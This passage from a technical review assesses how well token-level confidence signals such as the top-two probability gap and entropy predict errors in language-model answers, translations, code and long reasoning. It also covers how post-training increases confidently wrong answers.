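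Answer length explains little of the result. On PopQA, longer answers had slightly lower scores, but this correlation almost disappeared when Gabriel and Wang controlled for wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation between length and score (about −0.18) remained for Llama and Mistral.

The study has several limits, most of which Gabriel and Wang list. It covers only short English answers from memory, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one fixed number of candidates. The judge is a Qwen model, which may favour answers from the smaller Qwen model. Gabriel and Wang also warn that the score can't be expected to catch falsehoods to which the model gives high probability. Their rule for finding the first content token doesn't mention articles, so an answer that begins with "The" may get its score from that word.

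The main limitation for a gap monitor is that the study tested an entropy-based first-token score, not the gap. With 100 candidates, an exact tie between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and a gap of 0, but scores 0.85. A distribution with one token at 0.80 and twenty others at 0.01 each has a gap of 0.79 but scores only 0.76. The first-token score would therefore rank the tie as more confident, so its success doesn't show that the gap at the same token would do as well.

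### Comparing the rival answers

Neither measure accounts for what the candidate tokens mean. Goldshtein (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, points out that a model can assign the same probabilities to "big" and "small" as to "big" and "huge", even though only the first pair indicates uncertainty about the fact.

Goldshtein's detector, GURI, is a small trained model that receives the candidates' probabilities and a list of numbers that identifies each candidate token. Across three open-weight models and three question-answering benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.721 for a trained detector that used only the probabilities. Recording which tokens the candidates are therefore gives a monitor some of the information that the gap misses. GURI also beat the probability-only detector in 17 of 18 tests in which a detector trained on one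 model's answers judged another's without further training.

Another option is to compare whole answers. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, generate ten answers to a question and compute the probability of each by multiplying its token probabilities. If $p_1$ to $p_K$ are the highest of these, in descending order, their score is

$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

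This is a lower limit on the entropy over all possible answers. It treats every answer outside the top $K$ as if it were as probable as the last one inside, which is the same reasoning that gave the lower limit for a list of 20 tokens. With $K = 2$, the formula becomes

$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_2 - p_1(\ln p_1 - \ln p_2)$$

The bracket is the difference between the log probabilities of the two most likely answers, so this version is close to a gap monitor for whole answers. A lower PRO means less uncertainty. Answers with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.31 give a PRO of 0.74, and answers with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.39.

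Nguyen and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three sets of questions. PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the most likely answer alone and 0.646 for that answer's average logprob, so the rival answers added a little information. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, however, because the researchers set PRO's cut-off separately for each model and dataset with about 100 validation questions.

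### When the labels are wrong

An AUROC also depends on who or what graded the answers, and Mittal and Mittal (2026) show in *Does the Ranking Hold?* that this can cause serious problems. They tested four detectors on two models small enough for a phone or laptop, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4-bit precision. One detector is a "length-normalized token margin", calculated from the logprobs of the greedy answer. They give no formula, so it may be an average logprob rather than a top-two gap.

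On 200 TriviaQA questions, the token margin had an AUROC of 0.718 for Llama (95% confidence interval 0.573 to 0.838) and 0.887 for Qwen. Both figures are very uncertain because Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. The automatic matching of answers may also have rejected many correct ones, since Qwen's 2.5% accuracy is far below the 52% that Gabriel and Wang measured on TriviaQA for the 7-billion-parameter version.

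On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the token margin's scores fell to 0.481 and 0.564. Mittal and Mittal attribute the drop to the program that labelled the answers by word overlap with a list of options. The program marked about 60% of the answers as correct, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%.

A short calculation shows how much damage such labels can do. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, then

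$$A_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (A - 0.5)(a - b)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC with perfect labels, $a$ is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ is the share of answers marked wrong that really are right. Suppose 20% of the answers are right, and the program marks all of these as right along with half of the wrong ones. It then marks 60% as right, close to what Mittal and Mittal observed. Only a third of those really are, so $a$ is 1/3 and $b$ is 0, and a true AUROC of 0.80 shows up as 0.60.

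Faulty labels could therefore explain most of the fall, but not all of it. The token margin may also have done worse on TruthfulQA because models repeat popular misconceptions with high confidence. Separating the two causes would require reliable labels.

### Translation

Most sentences can be translated in several ways, so translation produces many harmless near-ties. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) measured how well two measures related to the gap, entropy and the chosen token's probability, find wrong tokens. They used translations by two open-weight models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. For each model and language, people had marked the errors in 634 translations. Marashian and colleagues used 100 of these to set thresholds and the other 534 for testing.

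The signals were weak. Entropy had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, depending on the model and language, and probability was no better. The study's main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Entropy averaged 0.13 for each model and probability 0.12, while random flagging scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B.

A monitor with an F1 of 0.13 gives a reviewer little help. Flagging tokens at random, at the rate errors occur, gives an F1 equal to that rate, so roughly 5% of tokens were wrong. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 50 errors, a monitor with 13% precision and recall would flag 50 tokens and catch six or seven errors, compared with two or three if it flagged 50 tokens at random.

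In one of their examples, token probabilities were misleading. Asked to translate the mock-archaic sentence "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian, the model wrote that the fields were being irrigated. The correct first word, "my", had a probability of only 0.086, while the wrong verb's four tokens had probabilities of 0.174, 0.93, 0.914 and 0.894. Flagging the least probable token would have marked the correct word. Averaging the verb's tokens gives 0.73, which would have hidden the error, whereas using the lowest value, 0.174, would have preserved the warning.

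Entropy was well calibrated but less useful for identifying errors. After Marashian and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, its average calibration error was 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama3-70B. When about 95% of tokens are right, a score that is high for almost every token will be close to the observed accuracy, even if it doesn't separate the wrong tokens from the rest.

Asking a model to rate each word of the translation gave similar results overall, though F1 was somewhat higher for Llama3-70B. The ratings correlated little with the token probabilities, so the two methods perform poorly for at least partly different reasons.

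### Code

Code has a clearer error label than most text because a program either passes its automatic tests or fails them. In the comparison by Chauhan and colleagues, the entropy of the least certain token predicted failure better than the mean gap did. A third method did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87. It ran the prompt ten more times and had a language model judge how many of the new programs would behave like the original. *Functional Entropy* (2026) supports that result on more than 1,700 problems in three programming languages, with methods that compare what sampled programs do having the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

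The gap can also decide when a model should think harder. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, compare it with entropy in this role. They start from an earlier finding that the first token of a new line is especially hard to predict, because it determines what the line will do. Their method, UnCert-CoT, works as follows:

1. At the start of each line, skip the indentation and compute the uncertainty of the first real token.
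2. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold $\tau$, write the line with greedy decoding.
3. If it is above $\tau$, generate several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a version of the line.
4. Keep the version with the highest mean top-two gap.

The two measures of uncertainty are

$$U_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{H}{\ln V} \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_{\text{gap}} = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$$

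where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A gap threshold of $\tau = 0.3$ therefore starts the extra reasoning whenever the gap is below 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues tested three models on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and the harder MHPP (210 problems). The table shows their pass rates as numbers of problems solved.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy decoding | Entropy trigger | Gap trigger |
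|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, HumanEval | 79 | 91 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MHPP | 49 or 52 | 55 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, MHPP | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 70 | 76 | 78 |
| CodeLlama 13B, MHPP | 34 | 40 | 38 |

(The paper gives two different pass rates for DeepSeek-Coder with greedy decoding on MHPP. The 6.1% gain in its abstract fits the higher one.)

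Both triggers helped all three models. DeepSeek-Coder gained most on HumanEval, where it solved 12 or 13 more problems. CodeLlama solved four to eight more on each benchmark, and Qwen2.5-Coder solved only one or two more. The two triggers never differed by more than two problems, which is too few to prefer one over the other, especially since the reasoning involves random sampling.

The entropy trigger was more sensitive to the threshold than the gap trigger. The entropy trigger improved results with $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.3, and the gap trigger with $\tau$ between 0.2 and 0.7. For the gap trigger, a $\tau$ of 0.2 starts the reasoning when the gap is below 0.8, and a $\tau$ of 0.7 starts it when the gap is below 0.3. Zhu and colleagues tried these thresholds on the same problems they used to score the method, so a new task may need different ones.

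The scaling of the entropy measure probably explains its narrower range. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an exact tie between two candidates has an entropy measure of only 0.07, too low to set off the entropy trigger at $\tau = 0.2$. Reaching that threshold takes as much entropy as eight equally likely tokens. The gap measure for the same tie is 1, the maximum. Despite this difference, the two triggers solved almost the same number of problems.

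This makes it doubtful that either trigger found the exact lines where the model would go wrong. Being selective did matter, because with $\tau$ below 0.1 the model reasoned before far more lines and did worse than with greedy decoding. But Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their triggers with the same amount of reasoning at randomly chosen lines. They also measured only how many programs passed, not whether the lines with small gaps contained the errors.

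Much of the gain came from choosing among several versions of a line. With the gap trigger, DeepSeek-Coder solved 92 HumanEval problems and 54 MHPP problems when it could choose, but 86 and 51 when it generated only one piece of reasoning. Choosing among complete programs by their mean gap worked much less well. The model solved 67 HumanEval problems by reasoning first, without any trigger, but only 55 when it generated several such programs and kept the one with the highest confidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the length of a program, over which an average reveals little about correctness. This is consistent with the low AUROC of the mean gap for the two Gemini models' programs.

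### Comparing results across tasks

The table lists the main results. It leaves out UnCert-CoT, which reports a pass rate but doesn't measure how well the gap predicts errors.

| Task and source | Signal | How answers were marked | Share correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, Farr and colleagues | Log gap between labels | Existing labels | Varies | 64.2 on a different scale (random is 50) |
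| HotpotQA, Chauhan and colleagues | Mean top-two gap | Language model with reference answers | 89–94% | 0.71–0.75 |
| SimpleQA, Chauhan and colleagues | Mean top-two gap | Language model with reference answers | 8–54% | 0.54–0.81 |
| PopQA, Gabriel and Wang | Entropy at the first token | Language model with reference answers | 19–27% | 0.84–0.90 |
| TriviaQA, Gabriel and Wang | Entropy at the first token | Language model with reference answers | 52–64% | 0.73–0.79 |
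| TriviaQA, Nguyen and colleagues | Probability of the whole answer | Word overlap above a cut-off | Not reported | 0.67–0.81 |
| TriviaQA, Mittal and Mittal | "Token margin", no formula | Exact match or word overlap | 2.5–6% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Translation, Marashian and colleagues | Entropy of each token | Errors marked by people | About 95% of tokens | 0.53–0.64 |
| Code, Chauhan and colleagues | Mean top-two gap | Automatic tests | 52–91% | 0.55–0.75 |

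The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the signals. The three TriviaQA rows take their questions from the same source but use different models and different rules for marking answers. The 0.89 in one of them is based on five correct answers. The translation row scores single tokens, while the others score whole answers or programs, and a token in a translation can be wrong in ways that a one-word reply can't.

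AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Almost any signal will separate questions that a model plainly can't answer from very easy ones, but errors are harder to predict in a set of uniformly difficult questions. A higher AUROC on PopQA than on HotpotQA could come from the questions, the models or the signal, and these experiments can't distinguish between the three.

At the same AUROC, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong can vary widely with the model's error rate. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. On HotpotQA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 7% of answers wrong, only 18% of the flagged answers would contain an error. On SimpleQA, where the same model gets 69% wrong, 87% of the flagged answers would.

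## How well it predicts errors in long reasoning

When a model's token-level confidence is averaged over long reasoning, the average includes many harmless choices of wording. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested whether such averages still predict errors. They found that token-level confidence was fairly good at separating questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, but much worse at separating right and wrong answers to the same question.

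### Hard questions and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the easy question right nine times and the hard one right once. A confidence score is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one.

The pooled answers include ten right and ten wrong ones, which form 100 right-wrong pairs. In 81 pairs, the right answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the score ranks them correctly. In another 18, both answers belong to the same question and have tied scores, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the right answer belongs to the hard question and the wrong one to the easy question, so the score ranks them incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5.

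This score would still help a reviewer decide which questions to check. Flagging everything with a score of 0 would catch nine of the ten errors. But the score couldn't help the reviewer find the one right answer to the hard question.

Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the two abilities separately. Within-question AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, averaged over the questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. For comparisons between questions they use a concordance index, or C-index. If $\bar{S}_q$ is the average score of a model's answers to question $q$ and $r_q$ is the share of them that are right, then

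$$C = \Pr\big(\bar{S}_q > \bar{S}_{q'} \;\big|\; r_q > r_{q'}\big)$$

with ties in the score again counting as half. It is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often also has the higher average confidence. Its scale is the same as AUROC's.

Other researchers now make the same separation. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also computes AUROC problem by problem. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a method that estimates confidence from earlier attempts at similar tasks. The method's lead over the model's stated confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05 when the researchers held question difficulty constant.

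### Results for five models

Zhou and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered each question 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses. The researchers averaged four signals over every token of a response: entropy, the logarithm of the top probability, DeepConf's signal, and a gap between logits.

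That gap isn't the top-two gap. It compares the most probable token with the twentieth:

$$\ell_{1,20} = \ln p_{(1)} - \ln p_{(20)} = z_{(1)} - z_{(20)}$$

The table compares this wide gap with the log of the top probability. The figures are averages over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Wide gap, within questions | Wide gap, between questions | Log top probability, within | Log top probability, between |
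|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.528 | 0.659 |

When one answer to a question is right and another is wrong, the wide gap ranks the right one higher about 62% of the time. The log of the top probability does so only 53% of the time, and for three of the five models it is within about one percentage point of chance (50%). DeepConf's signal performs about as well as the wide gap, and entropy performs about as poorly as the log of the top probability.

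The between-question figure was higher than the within-question figure for every combination of model, question set and signal. Part of this advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count only in the between-question comparison. Without them, the wide gap's between-question C-index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question figure was no longer statistically clear. An operator would therefore benefit more if users ask a mix of very easy and nearly impossible questions than if all their questions are of medium difficulty.

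Entropy's C-index of 0.664 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.33. This is consistent with the weak link with difficulty that Bao and colleagues found, although they measured difficulty by other models' failures.

### Why pooled results look better

Most tests pool all the answers, which hides how weakly the gap ranks answers to the same question. For the wide gap, the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Zhou and colleagues found that it ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. (The 58.3% differs from the 0.615 above because it gives more weight to questions with more such pairs.) On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled figure almost entirely reflects comparisons between questions.

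This is mostly because few pairs come from the same question. In a set of 30 equally difficult questions, only one pair in 30 would. Questions that the model always or never gets right reduce that share further, because they contribute no same-question pairs.

Tests with one answer per question, such as Chauhan and colleagues' comparison of short answers, include no pairs of answers to the same question. Their AUROCs are still the relevant figures for an operator who gets one answer per question and wants to know which to check. But a flag may mean only that the question is hard for the model, in which case correct answers to hard questions get flagged and wrong answers to easy ones go unreviewed.

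### What this implies for the top-two gap

The closest measure to the top-two gap that Zhou and colleagues tested is the log gap between the first and third most likely tokens. They compared it with wider gaps on a separate collection of responses. The first-to-third gap scored an average of 0.614 within questions and 0.738 between them, while the first-to-twentieth gap scored 0.625 and 0.761. Widening the gap improved both figures for the Qwen models and hardly changed them for the Gemma models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question figure stayed at about 0.50 for every gap tested.

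The first-to-third gap's score of about 0.61 may not apply to the top-two gap. When the top two tokens are nearly tied and the third is far behind, the first-to-third gap is large, so those tokens count as confident by that measure even though a near-tie monitor would flag them.

The choice between the log gap and the plain top-two gap may also matter more in long reasoning. If the top two probabilities change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the top-two gap rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998, while the log gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. When most tokens are nearly certain, the average log gap therefore depends heavily on how certain they are, while the average top-two gap depends mainly on the few uncertain tokens. The top probability and its logarithm also barely rise once a token is nearly certain, so the top-two gap may perform more like the top probability, which scored 0.528, than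 like the wide gap.

Evidence from multiple-choice questions suggests that the top-two gap and the top probability perform similarly. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that, for a Qwen model on English questions, the gap between answer options had an AUROC of 0.734 and the top probability had 0.736. For Jais, the other model, the figures were 0.600 and 0.615. But multiple choice is an easier case than long reasoning because the gap compares rival answers. Only a direct test would show how well the gap works in long reasoning.

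### Where the information is in a response

Zhou and colleagues also changed which part of each response they averaged. The table gives the results for the wide gap. The "final text" is what the model writes for the user after its reasoning.

| Part of the response | Within questions | Between questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Final text | 0.610 | 0.741 |
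| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The first 1,000 tokens are almost as good as the whole response for identifying hard questions, and even the first 500 reach a C-index of 0.691. A monitor could therefore warn a reviewer, or pass the question to a stronger model, long before the answer is finished.

Those same tokens contain no information about whether this particular attempt will succeed. One likely reason is that the attempts haven't yet diverged, or the model hasn't yet made its mistake. For any one question, a rule that abandoned attempts with a low average gap after 1,000 tokens would discard right and wrong attempts at about the same rate.

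The end of a response carries more information about whether it is correct. Averaging over only the last 5% of each response gave the wide gap a within-question AUROC of 0.651, the best of the windows tested. Using the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B.

The choice of tokens matters more for the top probability. Its within-question AUROC rose from 0.528 for the whole response to 0.585 for the last 1,000 tokens, and its C-index rose from 0.659 for the whole response to 0.709 for the first 1,000. If the top-two gap behaves similarly, an operator should average the beginning and the end separately, because a single average over the whole response would do worse on both measures.

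The answer tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633. On this measure, they were the best of the segments compared (reasoning, final text and answer) for four of the five models. For every model, however, they were worse than the reasoning or the final text at identifying hard questions, so an operator who scores only the answer tokens loses some information about which questions to check.

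The signal near the end doesn't come only from the answer tokens. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens left the within-question AUROC at 0.63. When Zhou and colleagues divided the final text into quarters, the AUROCs were 0.537, 0.535, 0.568 and 0.621, so the last quarter was the most informative. They caution that the content changes along with the position, so this doesn't show which of the two is responsible for the difference.

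In the table, the final text alone scores nearly the same as the whole response on both measures, so an operator who can't see the hidden reasoning may still be able to flag likely errors. The provider would have to return the 20 most likely candidates for each visible token, which OpenAI's interface doesn't do for reasoning models.

### Token types, word pieces and length

Average confidence also depends on the kind of text in the response. Across the five models, the wide gap averaged 14.6 for word-like tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for tokens with digits. The top probability follows the same pattern, with a geometric mean of about 0.77 for words and 0.98 for digits.

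Suppose one response is 80% words and 20% digits, and another is 60% words and 40% digits. With these averages, the first scores 16.3 and the second 18.0. A reviewer comparing them would see a difference that comes only from the amount of arithmetic, because the model is no more confident about either kind of token in the second response.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this by averaging each of the four types separately and giving them equal weight. For Qwen3-8B, the C-index rose from 0.767 to 0.807 and the within-question AUROC from 0.674 to 0.684. The correction improved both figures for four of the five models. For the fifth, Gemma 4-E4B, it raised the C-index but slightly lowered the within-question AUROC.

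Words that the model splits into several tokens have a similar effect. Across 137 million two-piece words, the wide gap averaged 15.1 for the first piece and 21.4 for the second, the same pattern as in the "Barack" example. But leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers raised the within-question AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.003, depending on the signal, and helped in at most 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Grouping tokens into words may still help reviewers find a doubtful word, but it does little to improve how well the score predicts errors in a long response.

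Length is another possible confounder. Shorter attempts at a problem are more often right, so a confidence score could rank a problem's attempts well just by reflecting their length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a test that subtracts each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length. The test then fits one line across all problems to predict the score from the length, and computes AUROC from the residuals. Applying it to the wide gap would show how much of its 0.615 is independent of length.

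The full sequence of confidence values may be more informative than an average. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a system trained on the full sequence separated right from wrong attempts better than fixed summaries did. This held on the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions with several plausible options, success depended more on the size of the model. The weak within-question results above may therefore understate how informative the full sequence is, but training such a system requires answers that someone has already marked.

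### Choosing among several answers

Some systems generate many answers to a question and use confidence to pick one, but confidence is weaker at comparing answers to the same question. With 256 attempts per question, a majority vote was right 78.71% of the time, averaged over the models and question sets, while choosing the answer with the highest average of DeepConf's signal was right 73.85%. A reviewer with several conflicting answers would therefore do better to start with the most common one than with the most confident one.

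Confidence did help slightly as a weight in a vote. Zhou and colleagues built a method that uses the two ends of a response for different decisions:

1. Generate attempts at a question until 32 of them have an average wide gap above a threshold in their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 attempts.
2. Rank the attempts by their average wide gap over the last 500 tokens.
3. Give each answer a vote equal to its rank, so that the most confident attempt counts most.

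| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 attempts | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 attempts | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early rule, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early rule, weighted vote | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method was more accurate than 256 equal votes and used 82% fewer tokens, but stopping at 32 attempts saved even more tokens. The early rule was only 0.17 percentage points more accurate than stopping at 32 attempts and used about 40% more tokens. Most of the improvement, 1.10 points, came from weighting the votes.

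Voting results are also weak evidence of how well a signal ranks answers. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five attempts give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The signal ranks the answers perfectly, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote 4 to 2. They therefore measured AUROC directly instead of relying on the accuracy of methods such as DeepConf.

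### The same problem with different numbers

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, ran a test that falls between the two comparisons. They used templates, which are problems with blanks for the names, objects and numbers. Each model answered each version once, with up to 1,000 versions per template, and the researchers computed AUROC within each template. The versions need the same steps, so they differ much less in difficulty than unrelated questions do. The answers contain step-by-step working, but they come from older models that don't produce the very long reasoning in the tests above.

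The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on templates for school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic), finance (FinChain) and engineering (EngTrace). Self-certainty ranks answers in the same order as DeepConf's signal would with 50 candidates.

| Signal | GSM-Symbolic | FinChain | EngTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
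| Edit distance from correct answers | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Hidden-state distance from correct answers | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

None of the confidence signals was much better than guessing, and their performance varied between models. On GSM-Symbolic, the score for self-certainty ranged from 0.740 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.392 for Qwen-2.5-72B, whose wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. An operator who applied the Llama model's rule to the Qwen model would tend to send right answers to the reviewer before wrong ones.

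Perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5 on GSM-Symbolic for all seven models. Because the models used greedy decoding, low perplexity means a high average log top probability, so wrong answers tended to look more certain than correct ones. The length effect that Vashurin and colleagues found on GSM8K could be one cause, but it can't easily explain why wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B tended to have higher entropy (AUROC 0.682, compared with 0.319 for perplexity). The two measures normally rise and fall together, so these perplexity results need confirmation.

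The distance measures in the last two rows compare a new answer with up to 200 correct answers to other versions of the same template, without using token probabilities. Edit distance counts how many words, numbers and symbols must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the new answer into the closest correct one. Hidden-state distance averages the model's internal numbers over the answer and measures how far that average is from the usual range for correct answers.

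Both methods need a supply of correct answers to nearly identical problems. An organisation that processes thousands of similar forms or calculations may have such answers, and could use them to check individual outputs where token confidence predicts errors little better than chance. Neither method can be used for questions without close precedent.

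## Errors made with high confidence, and the signals that catch them

In the template tests above, some models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A confident error is a wrong output with high token-level confidence. Its top-two gaps look like those of correct text, so a gap monitor can catch it only with a threshold that also flags most of the correct output.

### How a wrong token gets a large gap

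A model's token probabilities depend on its training and on the text so far, and either can cause errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares answering a factual question to a lookup. The subject of the question activates an association stored in the model's weights, and the token probabilities reflect how strong that association is. If the model has learned a strong false association, the wrong answer gets a high probability and the gap is usually large.

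A mistake earlier in the text or in hidden reasoning can also lead a model to make an error with high confidence. Suppose a model adds up an invoice, gets 240 instead of 204, and then adds 10% tax. The total of 264 is correct for the wrong subtotal, so the gaps at its digits can be close to 1. Small gaps might appear only at the digits of the subtotal. If a tool or an earlier message supplied the 240, all of the model's own tokens may have large gaps.

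An omission may leave nothing to flag, as with the invoice's missing due date. If a model summarises a medicine leaflet and leaves out a warning, every token in the summary can be correct.

### How post-training widens the gap

A base model learns only to predict text. Developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

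*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, for models fine-tuned with human feedback, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than token probabilities. Later work found that stated confidence also tends to be too high, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

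Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the problem to the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning, like the original training, minimises cross-entropy. If 70% of the training texts continue with one token and 30% with another, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, a gap of 0.40. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead. If the first token earns even a slightly higher average reward, the expected reward is highest when that token has all the probability, a gap of 1. Common methods limit the size of each update, but Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates still push the model towards near-certainty.

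DPO acts on the log gap directly. For answers of one token, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ are the log gaps between the preferred and the rejected token before and after training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss keeps falling as the new log gap grows and never reaches zero, so training always pushes the gap wider, whether or not the preferred answer is true.

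Recent measurements are consistent with this account. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving a monitor less variation to rank answers by. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left the model overconfident. The paper suggests that this happened because the model's sampled answers rarely had moderate confidence to begin with, so training had few such answers to reinforce.

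### How many confident errors post-training adds

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained "instruct" versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns below show those counts divided by the total number of answers in that confidence range.

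| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, instruct | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share wrong, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

High confidence therefore became a much weaker sign that an answer was right. Still, 84% to 95% of the instruct models' errors had a confidence below 0.95. An operator could catch those errors by reviewing every answer below that level, but would have to check 60% to 76% of all answers.

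Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the chat format in which people normally use instruct models. When Huang and colleagues gave the instruct models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. Removing the chat format therefore eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. These counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the models' weights explain most of the increase.

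The size of the increase is also uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rose 35-fold in the main comparison but only tenfold in the test of prompt formats. Confident errors rose for every model.

Further training can undo some of the damage. After Xie and colleagues gave an instruct version of Qwen3-4B more supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks, the model's average AUROC on those tasks rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Huang and colleagues capped how far DPO can widen the log gap, which reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. Both methods require access to the model's weights. Methods that don't change the weights, including an entropy threshold, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

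### Corrections that a model doesn't make

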